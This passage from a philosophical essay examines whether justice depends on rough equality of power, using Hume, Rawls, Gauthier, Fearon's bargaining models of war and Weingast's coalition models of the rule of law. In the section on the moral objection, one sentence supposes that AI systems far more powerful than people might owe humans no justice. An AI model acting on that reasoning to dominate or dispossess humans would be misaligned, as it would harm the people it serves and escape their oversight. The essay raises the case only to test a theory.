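Hume's condition reached modern political philosophy mainly through John Rawls. In section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls listed the circumstances in which human cooperation is possible and necessary. In these circumstances, people live in the same territory at the same time, goods are moderately scarce, and individuals are similar enough in physical and mental powers that none can dominate the rest. Rawls acknowledged that his account "largely follows that of Hume".

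Rawls, though, kept strength from deciding what justice requires by asking what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, wealth, strength or intelligence. Nobody in that position can threaten the others into giving him more, because nobody knows whether he is strong. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes Rawls's statement that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

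Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Beyond the Social Contract* that Hume's condition still affects whom Rawls's principles are for. Rawls's parties do not know whether they are rich or clever, but they do know that they are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", so they have no reason to guard against being born with a severe mental disability. Rawls himself named disability and the treatment of animals as problems on which his theory might fail, and left open whether they lay outside justice or his theory was wrong about them.

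Some of Rawls's followers think his theory can include severely disabled people without giving up its foundations. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, argues for including them on the basis of Rawls's Kantian commitments, which concern respect for persons rather than bargaining strength. Elsewhere, Rawls based a person's claim to equal justice on their capacity for a sense of justice.

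David Gauthier took a harder line in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that morality consists of the constraints that rational people, each pursuing their own interests, would accept in a bargain. This is justice as mutual advantage, the view that rules of justice are terms each party does better by accepting than refusing. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn, and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He told readers whose moral intuitions conflicted with this to trust the theory.

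Gauthier's test differs slightly from Hume's. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, whom Van Schoelandt cites, explains that Gauthier excludes those who offer able-bodied adults nothing "beyond what the latter can obtain unilaterally". The hen would fail this test despite her eggs. So would a person whose care would cost more than the value of anything they could produce. Elderly people who need care pass, because Gauthier thought they had paid for it by working earlier in life.

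### The moral objection

Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), and Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), rejected the idea that weakness can put someone outside justice. Many people think a main purpose of justice is to protect the weak from the strong. If so, a theory that ends this protection once the strong become strong enough takes it away from those who need it most.

Zagorac reports that Barry reversed the roles by supposing that humans met a species with far more advanced technology. Humans would then be in the position of the creatures in paragraph 18, and on Hume's account the newcomers would owe them no justice. The same would follow if AI systems became that much more powerful than people. A reader who thinks that taking everything from humans would wrong them, and not merely be unkind, rejects Hume's conclusion.

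If helplessness cancels the claims of justice, an oppressor could free himself from his obligations by completely disarming his victims. Hume has some protection against this objection, because he was writing of power "firmly established in nature", and he called men's power over women a tyranny. But if the argument depends on whether restraint is useful to the powerful, it is hard to see why the origin of the imbalance should matter, since a completely disarmed people can inflict no more inconvenience than a naturally weak one.

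Nussbaum starts from real people, among them Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents. She has cerebral palsy and a severe mental disability, and she will never walk, talk or read. She needs others to wash, dress and feed her. Jamie Bérubé, a three-year-old with Down syndrome, will probably hold a job one day but will need his parents more than most children do. Nussbaum argues that both are citizens, and that theorists go badly wrong if they first design society's basic institutions for other people and only then consider what to do about Sesha and Jamie.

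She also argues that such dependence is common. Everyone begins life helpless, and many people become so again through injury, illness or old age. She cites an American estimate from 1998 that nearly one household in four was caring for a relative or friend over fifty. Somebody has to do this work, usually a woman and often without pay. Dividing it fairly is a question of justice even on Hume's terms, because the people who might have to do it can resist and resent an unfair share. So calling Sesha's care a matter of kindness does not settle who should have to provide it.

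Self-interested people have a reason to support those who are ill, injured or old, because any of them may need the same support later. They have less reason to support someone like Sesha, who has needed care since birth and will never be able to return it, which makes her case the hardest for justice as mutual advantage.

### Explaining justice without defending it

One reply, which Sugden defends, is that Hume was explaining how people come to have rules of justice, not deciding who deserves them. In the *Treatise*, Hume presented his work as an experimental science of human nature, and he used "justice" as the customary name for a particular set of rules about property and promises. He wanted to know why people follow these rules and come to regard breaking them as wrong. Even if his explanation leaves Sesha out, it does not imply that anyone may neglect her. Obligations of humanity are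 moral obligations too, but they differ from obligations of justice in what causes people to feel them.

Cruise gives a similar defence against the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who worried that theories of this kind would let people use anyone who cannot contribute as a subject in pain experiments, or bronze them as lifelike statues. Hume thought we are obliged to do something whenever we would disapprove, from a neutral point of view, of someone failing to do it. Nearly everyone would disapprove of the experiments and the statues, so they would be wrong on Hume's account, though he might not call them unjust.

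This clears Hume of the charge of indifference, but it doesn't support the justification version of the thesis, which concerns what people owe. It also leaves the weak with the kind of protection that Zagorac found inadequate. Hume's explanation may also be mistaken. His friend Adam Smith thought it relied too much on reflection about what benefits society. Pack and Schliesser (2006) explain in *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice* that Smith observed that few people ever consider how necessary justice is to society, yet everyone hates fraud and injustice and likes to see them punished. He thought Hume had neglected resentment as a source of justice. If Smith was right, the creatures in paragraph 18 might have allies in human bystanders who resented their treatment and, unlike the creatures, could make others feel the effects of that resentment.

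### A convention that protects people who cannot contribute

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, defends mutual advantage itself. He argues that the objection assumes a "Contribution Requirement", a rule that only those who add to the benefits of cooperation may share in them. He thinks the theory can do without this rule, and he offers a model of a society that shares with everyone. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, sets out its assumptions:

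- Rational, self-interested people meet in pairs over an indefinite number of rounds, with new partners each time.
- In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient.
- An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient can do nothing.
- Chance assigns the roles, and anyone may be inactive in some rounds. Some people may be inactive in all of them.

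By convention, providers in this society offer half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. People become guilty by offering an innocent person less than half, and active recipients reject whatever a guilty provider offers. Someone who gives an inactive partner nothing gains in that round but loses later, when others refuse to share with him or accept his offers. The convention works only if people know one another's records and expect to keep meeting.

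Everyone who is sometimes inactive also benefits from a rule of sharing with inactive people. Vanderschraaf considered a person with the worst luck, who meets only inactive recipients when she is a provider. She still does better under universal sharing than under sharing only with active recipients, if she herself is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

Sugden has a simpler version, based on the collections British workers held for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period, one worker falls ill and the others contribute. Anyone who fails to contribute when he should loses his right to be helped until he contributes again. Sugden then adds a few workers who can fall ill but can never contribute, and who never lose their right to be helped.

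Suppose twelve workers agree to support whichever one of them falls ill each month, though two of them can never contribute. Each contributor gives up 1 point, and the sick worker receives 3 points from each contribution. An able worker has a one in twelve chance of falling ill and receiving 27 points from the nine other able workers. Otherwise, he contributes 1 point. Compared with having no scheme, he gains an average of 27/12 − 11/12, or about 1.33 points a month. If he skips a contribution, he saves 1 point but loses his cover for the next month, which is worth 2.25 points on average. As long as the group is likely to last, he does better by contributing, even when the sick colleague can never repay him.

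Suppose the ten able workers agree to drop the two others. Each then gives up points in only nine cases out of twelve, and his average gain rises to 1.5 points. All ten would therefore gain by changing the inclusive rule together, even though none of them gains by breaking it alone.

Eriksson bases her objection on this difference. She grants that the model shows how sharing with permanently inactive people could persist, but asks why self-interested people would set up punishments to enforce it when they could do better by leaving the inactive people out. They would have to identify whom to exclude, which is usually possible when disabilities are severe and lifelong. She notes that rational people will keep up almost any behaviour under the right system of punishments, so the twelve workers could just as well sustain a rule of shunning the two who cannot contribute and punishing anyone who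 helps them.

Other writers have tried to show that everyone can contribute. Some point out that certain disabilities matter only because of how people's surroundings are designed, as when a wheelchair user faces stairs instead of a ramp. Others suggest that vulnerable people contribute love or trust. Eriksson replies that self-interested people would build the ramps only if they expected to gain more than they spent. She also finds it implausible that a person's share of what they need to survive should depend on making someone else feel loved. These arguments bring in only some of the people Gauthier excluded.

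Sugden agrees that the relationship between able workers and people who can never contribute is not mutually advantageous. But he thinks the workers might include them in the scheme anyway, because it is a small step from "everyone who is well should contribute" to "everyone who is well should contribute if they can", and because it would be inhumane to refuse. Once the workers have taken that step, self-interest helps to keep the rule in place even when they feel less humane, because those who break it risk losing their own cover.

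Van Schoelandt separates three forms of the objection, which helps to show how much Vanderschraaf has achieved. The first is that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, and one working model refutes it. The second is that such a system does not guarantee their protection. This is true, so defenders have to argue that no theory of justice should have to give guarantees. The third is that such a system probably would not protect them, which is still an open question. Vanderschraaf suspects that, without a contribution requirement, justice as mutual advantage may include too much, since a society could extend it to embryos and some animals.

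### What remains of the four versions

The argument from usefulness supports the justification version only if the weak do not count as part of the public, and anyone who believes that Sesha has a claim of justice to her care has to reject that version. Gauthier was willing to accept the consequences, but he gave others little reason to do so beyond confidence in his theory.

The claim that law depends on rough equality is more convincing as an account of how law began. If Sugden is right, practices of mutual aid begin between people who can help each other and only later extend to those who cannot. Hume similarly describes justice spreading outwards from the family. Both accounts make it plausible that rules begin among people with something to offer one another, although neither is historical evidence that they did.

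The scope version needs the same amendment here as it did for the hens, which is that law also protects those whom someone with power chooses to defend. The sick workers' scheme shows that this protection can be more secure than it first appeared. An able worker who stops caring about his vulnerable colleagues still has a selfish reason to pay, because the others will punish him if he doesn't.

He has that reason only because he needs the others. Any able worker may fall ill, and his colleagues can then refuse to help him. In Vanderschraaf's model, active recipients can destroy what a guilty provider has made. The weak need no power of their own in either scheme, but their protectors must be able to hurt one another. A provider who never fell ill, and whose goods nobody else could destroy, would lose nothing by keeping everything. The stability version therefore still holds for the protectors.

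## When restraint pays the stronger party

A provider who never falls ill, and whose goods nobody can destroy, is an extreme case. The weak can do at least some harm to most strong parties, or provide something those parties would miss. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can help calculate how much potential harm or loss makes restraint worthwhile. These calculations assume that the stronger party cares only about its own gains, so any protection they predict for the weak does not depend on kindness.

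### Patience and the threat of retaliation

The prisoner's dilemma that Hobbes's neighbours faced has four payoffs: T (temptation) for attacking alone, R (reward) when both hold back, P (punishment) when both attack, and S ("sucker") for holding back alone. In any prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and the neighbours raid each other's crops but don't kill each other, so they meet again every year.

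Each can now threaten the other with future raids. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter of Eric Rasmusen's textbook on game theory, describes a simple threat called the grim strategy, in which a player holds back until somebody attacks, then attacks for ever. Whether it deters anyone depends on patience, δ, the value today of a point due next year. With a patience of 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 today and a point the year after 0.81. A point every year for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

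A neighbour who always holds back gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If he attacks, he gets T this year and P every year afterwards, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Someone with a patience of 0.9 would get 30 points from lasting peace and 14 from one successful raid followed by an endless feud, so he leaves his neighbour's crops alone.

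Now suppose one neighbour is stronger and does better in a feud. If he gets 2 points a year from it instead of 1, his threshold rises to 0.67, and at 2.5 points it is 0.8. If he gets 3, as much as peace would bring him, the threshold is 1. He would have to value a point a thousand years from now as highly as a point today, because a raid would bring him 2 extra points this year and he would lose nothing later.

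The weaker neighbour's patience can't make up for this. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor 2010) explains that when two players differ in patience, the grim strategy sustains cooperation only if each player's own patience passes the threshold. Even if the weaker neighbour dreads a feud and cares deeply about the future, the stronger one decides whether to start it.

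Restraint can also fail because the weak have too little to offer. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes a version of the game in which helping costs the helper c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. The threshold is then c/b. The paper also notes that unequal costs and benefits can represent an imbalance of power. In this game, the weak player can retaliate only by refusing to help. If helping costs the strong player 1 point and brings back help worth 4, he needs a patience of only 0.25. If the weak player's help is worth 1.25, the strong player needs 0.8, and if it is worth 1 or less, he has no reason to keep helping.

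Hume described a one-off case of this kind, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so both lose their harvests. If they expected to share many harvests, they would have a reason to help each other, unless they knew which harvest would be the last. Neither would help with that one, so neither would lose any future help by refusing at the harvest before it, and so on back to the first. *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that in long games of fixed length, real people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds. Even so, a strong party that knows when it will stop needing the weak can reason backwards from that date in the same way.

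Retaliation also requires the victim to survive, as Hoekstra pointed out about Hobbes's natural condition. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A party strong enough to win outright needs a different reason for restraint.

### A war the stronger side will probably win

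Suppose that peace brings the stronger side r points a year. At any time it can start one decisive war, which costs it c points. It wins with probability p and then collects a prize of v points every year for ever. If it loses, it gets nothing more. Peace is worth r/(1 − δ) and war is worth pv/(1 − δ) − c, the form that Fearon uses for wars between states. The stronger side therefore keeps the peace if

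r ≥ pv − (1 − δ)c.

Suppose patience is 0.9 and the prize is 10 points a year. If the sides are evenly matched and each would lose 20 points by fighting, each needs at least 5 − 2 = 3 points a year to keep the peace. If one side is almost certain to win (p = 0.99) and would lose only 1 point by fighting, it needs at least 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 points a year.

How much this leaves for the other side depends on how much peace produces in total. Peace may produce more than the victor's prize, because war could destroy trade, skills and willing work that nobody can seize. The table compares a peace that yields 14 points a year with one that yields 10, and includes a case between them.

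| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of war | Points a year it needs | Most the weaker side can keep if peace yields 14 | Most the weaker side can keep if peace yields 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

Inequality therefore worsens the terms for the weak long before it removes their protection. They have nothing left to bargain with only when they can neither resist nor add anything by living in peace. In the formula, this means p is 1, c is 0 and peace yields no more than the prize. People who add nothing are still protected if they can resist, as the 7 points in the top row show. If peace yields 14, people who cannot resist at all could still keep up to 4 points because they are useful. If supporting the weak uses up more than they contribute, so that peace yields only 9, evenly matched sides can still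 agree, but an overwhelmingly stronger side cannot get its 9.8 from peace and does better by fighting.

These figures are the most a strong side would offer, and one that bargains hard could offer far less. The least the weaker side would accept is what it could get by fighting. Between equals that is also 3 points a year, so each can insist on a decent share. A side with one chance in a hundred of winning a ruinous war would gain nothing by fighting, so it has reason to accept almost any terms. Under the model, the strong would let such people live but might leave them badly off.

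The figure of 4.2 points also depends on the victor being unable to force the losers to produce what they would have produced willingly. Suppose instead that he can put them to work under guard, as the stronger party could with Hume's helpless creatures, and that he collects 13 points a year after paying the guards. The prize is then 13, he needs 12.77, and the most that the weak can keep falls to 1.23.

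Patience favours restraint in the raiding game, where an attack brings an immediate gain and later losses, but it can favour fighting a decisive war, where the losses come first and the gain may last for ever. Evenly matched sides with a patience of 0.5 would not fight even if peace brought them nothing, because they would value the possible gains at less than the 20 points lost in the war. With a patience of 0.99, each would need 4.8 points a year from peace to refrain from fighting. A far-sighted strong party may therefore be a reliable trading partner, yet be more willing than a short-sighted one to accept losses in a war that removes its partner permanently.

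### A settlement exists at any balance of power

Fearon proved a more general result. Two parties have $100 to divide, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each of them ($50 on average, less the cost), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if the prize counts as 1, the first party wins with probability p, and the parties' costs are a and b, both prefer peace whenever the first party's share lies between p − a and p + b.

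The width of this bargaining range depends on the costs of war, not on who is stronger. Changing the odds shifts the range but doesn't close it. If one party's chance of winning the $100 rises to 95 per cent, war is worth $75 to that party and less than nothing to the other, so both would rather split the money, with $80 for the stronger party and $20 for the weaker. Fearon's result therefore counts against the idea that peace requires rough equality, though a fair peace may still require it.

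Fearon assumed that the parties can divide what they are fighting over and that they don't like gambling for its own sake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even without these assumptions, there is an agreement both sides would prefer to war. If two princes want one throne, they can draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

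Powell also points out that most such models assume that armed peace costs nothing. Suppose the stronger side has a 0.9 chance of winning a war that would cost it 10, so it needs at least 8 points a year to prefer peace. If peace brings it 9 but it has to spend 2 on guarding against the weaker side, it is left with 7 and does better by attacking. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring it indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The weaker side's ability to do harm protects it by making war costly, but can also give the stronger side a reason to get rid of it.

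A settlement is useful only if both sides can find it. If both sides are certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no division of $100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree in this way because each side has secrets and a reason to mislead the other. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, but it could not prove this without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. Russia conceded too little, and Japan attacked.

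By this reasoning, peace depends less on the parties being equal than on their agreeing about how unequal they are. Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute. Since Melos was almost sure to lose a war, both sides seem to have had reason to prefer this settlement to fighting. The Melians turned it down partly because they hoped Sparta would rescue them.

### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

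Even parties who agree on each side's chances of winning may fight if those chances are about to change, because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain. This is called the commitment problem.

Suppose two states share a prize of 10 points a year, and each values a point next year at 0.9 of a point today, which makes the whole prize worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it and will lose 20 points to the war, so fighting is worth 30 to each. Splitting the prize evenly forever is worth 50 to each. But next year one state's chance of winning will rise to 0.7 and stay there. Its rival will then be able to get only 10 by fighting, the same as 1 point a year, so the rising state will offer no more than that. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize this year, its rival can expect 10 points now and a future worth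 9 today. That total of 19 is less than the 30 it can expect from fighting now, so the rival attacks at once.

Both states would prefer the even split, and the rising state would gladly promise it, but nothing would make that state keep the promise next year. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", not necessarily an attack. He thinks this kind of fear made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and any Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

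Whether the declining state attacks depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the rising state's chance went up only to 0.55, its rival could expect 32.5 from accepting the change and would not attack. The outcome also depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's calculation, the rising state makes the demands and takes everything its rival would not fight for. Powell considers a declining state that makes the offers, and so needs to give the rising state only as much as it could win by fighting. With the same numbers, peace would then hold until the rising state's chance jumped to about 0.98. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side has received the value of fighting.

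Similar trouble arises when striking first is a great advantage. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning the $100. Attacking first is then worth $55 to either side, and no division gives both sides that much. An even split would still be better for both than war, but neither can trust the other to wait. Because the two sides are equal, the example supports Hobbes's view that equality without enforcement can lead to war.

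Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and war followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. But Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each concession strengthens the other side only slightly and the two sides never fight. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the weaker side does better to give in than to resist. People could lose their legal protections in the same way, without ever reaching a point at which resisting would leave them better off.

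Inside a working state, courts can solve the commitment problem by holding a party to its promise after it has grown stronger, unless it has become too strong for the courts to compel. Fearon mentions that the rising party can instead give away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they gained territory, by letting their rivals make compensating gains. This remedy works only if the strength can be transferred.

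### Disarmament agreements and slave contracts

The American economist James Buchanan applied similar reasoning to the beginnings of law in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, he thought that self-interest could lead people to accept legal rights even if they were not naturally equal. His view contradicts the origin version of the equality thesis.

Buchanan imagined two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's, until neither can do better by changing his own behaviour. The result, which Buchanan called the natural distribution, may be very unequal. But both can gain by agreeing to spend less effort on attack and defence and more on producing food. This disarmament agreement is their first law. In an example from the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the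 stronger person has 10 units and the weaker 2 before the agreement. Each gains 5 units from it, which leaves the weaker with 7, still less than half of the stronger's 15.

Two people may not both accept a rule that each keeps what he produces. If one of them farms badly but steals well, he could do worse under that rule than without any law. Buchanan concluded that the better farmer might first have to hand over some of his goods before both would agree to respect each other's property.

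If the two are even more unequal, the stronger can kill the weaker or, more profitably, let him work and take what he makes. Buchanan thought they might then agree on something like a slave contract, in which the weaker works for the stronger and keeps a little more than bare subsistence, and both save the effort of fighting over the produce. He admitted this was a "somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery" and said he included it to make his theory fully general.

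The weak person agrees only in the sense that he prefers these terms to what the strong person would otherwise do to him. Few people would call that consent, and the argument gives no reason to think the arrangement just. Buchanan was also explaining how law could arise, not how it did. But if recognised officials applied the terms and most people followed them, the result would be a legal order among people of grossly unequal power. It would fall far short of the rule of law, because the strong person would have a reason to keep the terms only while doing so left him better off than breaking them.

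The terms can also change. In Buchanan's example, the person with 15 units comes to believe that each of them would now have 6 units without law. He may agree to a new division of 13 and 9, because the old one has become hard to defend. The same reasoning applies when inequality grows. Suppose two equals each have 11 units under law and would each have 6 without it. Then one becomes strong enough to get 12 without law, so he now loses by respecting the other's 11 units. They could still agree on a division that gave him more than 12 of the 22, but that would change rights both had taken as settled, because one of them had become better at taking things.

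### Error, loyalty, conscience and other people

The grim strategy makes no allowance for mistakes. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance that one neighbour will mistake an accident for an attack, the chance that peace lasts seventy years is slightly less than half. More forgiving strategies reduce this danger, but they also reduce the penalty for a real attack. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

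A strong party's mistakes about its own strength are especially dangerous to the weak. In the contest model, a side that is no stronger than its opponent needs 3 points a year. If it wrongly believes it has a 99 per cent chance of an easy victory, it will demand 9.8, and an opponent who can hold out for 3 will refuse. Hume thought the European colonists in the Americas made a mistake of this kind.

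Loyalty and anger can improve the position of the weak. People who are devoted to their country, or furious at an insult, may fight a war they expect to lose, and a strong party that knows this must expect heavier losses if it tries to conquer them. The weak can then keep more than their chances of winning would suggest. Fearon adds that a small group may choose to fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue, and gives the Finns and the Chechens as examples.

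A conscience can deter a raid that no amount of patience would. The strong neighbour who gets 3 points a year whether or not peace lasts, and 5 from a raid, gains 2 by raiding. If he would give up slightly more than 2 points to avoid feeling guilty about an unprovoked attack, the raid no longer pays. Buchanan took no position on whether people have such scruples, because he wanted to see how far self-interest alone could go, but he thought scruples affect how much enforcement a society needs. People who made an agreement may feel bound by their word. Their children inherit the rules without having promised anything, so he expected more of them to break the law. Nietzsche's account of how people forget the original bargain suggests the opposite. Models of self-interest can't settle which of them was right.

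All these calculations involve two parties, each acting as a single person. Powell shows that when a state contains rival factions, the faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country poorer if victory would improve its chances of staying in power.

Larger numbers also weaken the threat that holds a two-person agreement together. On Buchanan's island, each person knows that if he steals, the other will start stealing again. In a community of thousands, one person's theft has almost no effect on how the rest behave, so everyone has a reason to steal while hoping that others won't. Buchanan thought that people in such a community would appoint an outside agent to punish offenders, much as two boys playing marbles might ask a third to be referee. But an agent that can overpower the people it polices is the strongest party, and Buchanan saw "no obvious and effective means" of restraining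 it.

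## Coalitions and the ruler's need for helpers

Hart pointed out that no ruler can overpower everyone he polices without other people's cooperation. An enforcer who could would be as hard to restrain as Buchanan feared. This dependence on others is how people of very unequal strength can still live under law. Hobbes had already counted alliances among the dangers that face even the strongest man. A landlord far more powerful than any of his tenants may still have to obey the courts, as long as the people who might combine against him are together stronger than he is. However, people who could combine against someone powerful often don't.

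### Force and opinion

Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that since "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them. He used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that government benefits them, that their rulers have a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He thought even despots depended on opinion. A sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

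Hume argued that fear of a tyrant's own strength cannot explain why most people obey him, because one man can physically overpower very few others. Most people fear what others will do on his orders, and so rely on a guess about what those others think, which Hume called "the presumed opinion of others". The guess may be wrong. The sultan's guards might all loathe him and obey only because each expects the rest to obey.

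Some two centuries earlier, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie had asked why people put up with tyrants. *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, argues that nobody needs to attack a tyrant, because he falls when people stop serving him. They keep serving partly out of habit. The first generation submits to force, but later generations, La Boétie wrote, "obey without regret". People also serve for profit. He described five or six favourites who have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people who profit under them, and six thousand more under those.

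La Boétie's pyramid shows how Hume's remark about force is misleading. If the mamelukes have all the swords, force is on their side, and the farmers' opinion of the sultan hardly matters. A ruler needs helpers, but he may not need many, and he can pay them with what he takes from everyone else. Refusing to serve is also dangerous for anyone who does it alone.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

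*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) turned this into a model. A ruler faces two groups of citizens. He can stay in power with the support of either group, but he falls if both resist. He first decides whether to violate anyone's rights, and each group then decides whether to resist.

Suppose two groups each have 8 points a year, the ruler can seize 3 points from one of them, and a group loses 1 point by resisting. The seizure fails only if both groups resist. The ruler tries to rob group B. Group A keeps 8 points if it stays out and 7 if it resists, so it stays out. Group B would have 7 points if both resisted, but without group A's help it will have 4 if it resists and 5 if it submits, so it submits. The ruler succeeds even though the two groups are equally strong and could remove him together.

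Group A may think differently if it expects to be robbed itself. Suppose that if A abandons B this year, B will never help it, and the ruler will rob one of the two at random every year from then on. Group A would save 1 point now but lose an average of 1.5 points in each later year, so it does better by resisting if its patience is at least 0.4. A ruler who knows this leaves both groups alone, and neither has to resist.

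He can also try to buy one group's support. If he gives group A 1 of the 3 points he takes from B, group A has 9 points in a year when he keeps his word and 5 in a year when he robs it instead. Group A would have 8 points a year if the two groups protected each other, so it gains on average from the alliance as long as the chance of betrayal is less than one in four each year. The same balance of power can therefore support either limits that protect everyone or a partnership that exploits half the population. The outcome depends largely on what each group expects of the other.

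Groups find it harder to protect each other when they disagree about what counts as a violation. Group B may regard a wartime tax as robbery while group A thinks it fair. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts both groups will treat as violations, so that each can expect the other to resist when the ruler commits one. The ruler respects the constitution only because he expects to lose office if he doesn't. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

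Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s the Tories largely accepted the Crown's attacks on their rivals, the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties joined in removing him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that both parties condemned. The case fits the model well, although the Dutch army that William of Orange brought also contributed a good deal to James's fall.

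Writing down the limits is not enough, since most national constitutions last less than twenty years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, for powerful elites as well as ordinary citizens. A party that expects to lose everything if its rivals take office has a strong reason to break the rules first.

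### Law as a way to punish together

Hadfield and Weingast use a similar idea to explain law itself. In their model, a merchant sells to two buyers, who pay in advance. He can sometimes save money by cheating one of them, and the buyers can punish him only by refusing to buy from him for a year.

Suppose the price is 10 and honest delivery costs him 6, so each honest sale earns him 4. His patience is 0.9. If he cheats one buyer he saves 6 points, and a boycott by that buyer costs him a sale worth 3.6 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott him, he loses 7.2 and does better to be honest. With price P, delivery cost c and patience δ, it takes both buyers to deter him when

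δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

With these figures, c must lie between about 4.7 and 6.4. If there were more buyers and cheating saved 9 points instead of 6, he would lose only 0.9 from each lost sale, and it would take eleven boycotters to deter him. So punishment is still possible when the temptation to cheat is stronger, but it takes a larger coalition.

The buyers need to agree on what they are punishing. A shopkeeper who keeps no stock may suffer badly from a late delivery that another buyer would hardly notice, and neither can easily judge the other's complaint. Hadfield and Weingast suppose that some institution publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not. The institution doesn't need police, and their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court.

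The second buyer must also be willing to lose a year's trade over a wrong done to someone else. He has a selfish reason to join the boycott, because if he doesn't, the other buyer and the merchant will conclude that he no longer supports the scheme, and he will lose its protection. Suppose the goods are worth 15 points to him, and that without the scheme the merchant would cheat him one year in ten. He loses 3.5 points on average by boycotting. If the scheme prevented all cheating, he would gain 1.5 points a year, worth 13.5 today. If he is sure the other buyer will join, the boycott is worthwhile as long as the public rules cover at least 26 per cent of what he regards as cheating. People can therefore have good reason to enforce laws they often disagree with.

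From this need for willing punishers, Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that philosophers associate with the rule of law:

- The rules must be general, fairly stable, and applied as announced, or buyers cannot tell whether the scheme will protect them later.
- The rules must be clear and have one final interpreter, or some buyers will boycott when others don't. Hadfield and Weingast think this helps to explain why legal systems in complex societies usually have a single supreme court.
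- The reasoning must be impersonal and the judges neutral, so that people applying the rules to the same facts reach the same answer.
- The process must be public and open to argument, so that people can explain circumstances nobody else knew about.

The model proves that a scheme of this kind can sustain itself, but some of the links to particular features are conjectures. The model also starts with the scheme already in place. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) acknowledge that they don't yet know how to build a legal order where none exists.

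Hadfield and Weingast's most important result for the equality thesis is that the rules must protect the interests of every buyer whose help is needed to enforce them, because otherwise he will stop punishing wrongs done to others. The rules need not protect a third buyer whose boycott would make no difference. They observe that if the two needed buyers belong to an elite and the third is a peasant, the model allows the two to treat only wrongs against the elite as wrongs. The peasant gains protection if nobody knows which two of the three will be trading with the merchant next year, because then any of them may be needed.

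### Neighbours without judges

In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes a real example of dispersed punishment among ranchers in Shasta County, California. When cattle strayed and damaged a neighbour's land, the ranchers generally held their owner responsible, even where the law did not. They seldom sued. Instead, they kept a rough mental account of favours and injuries, gossiped about people who behaved badly, and occasionally threatened or harmed a persistent offender's animals.

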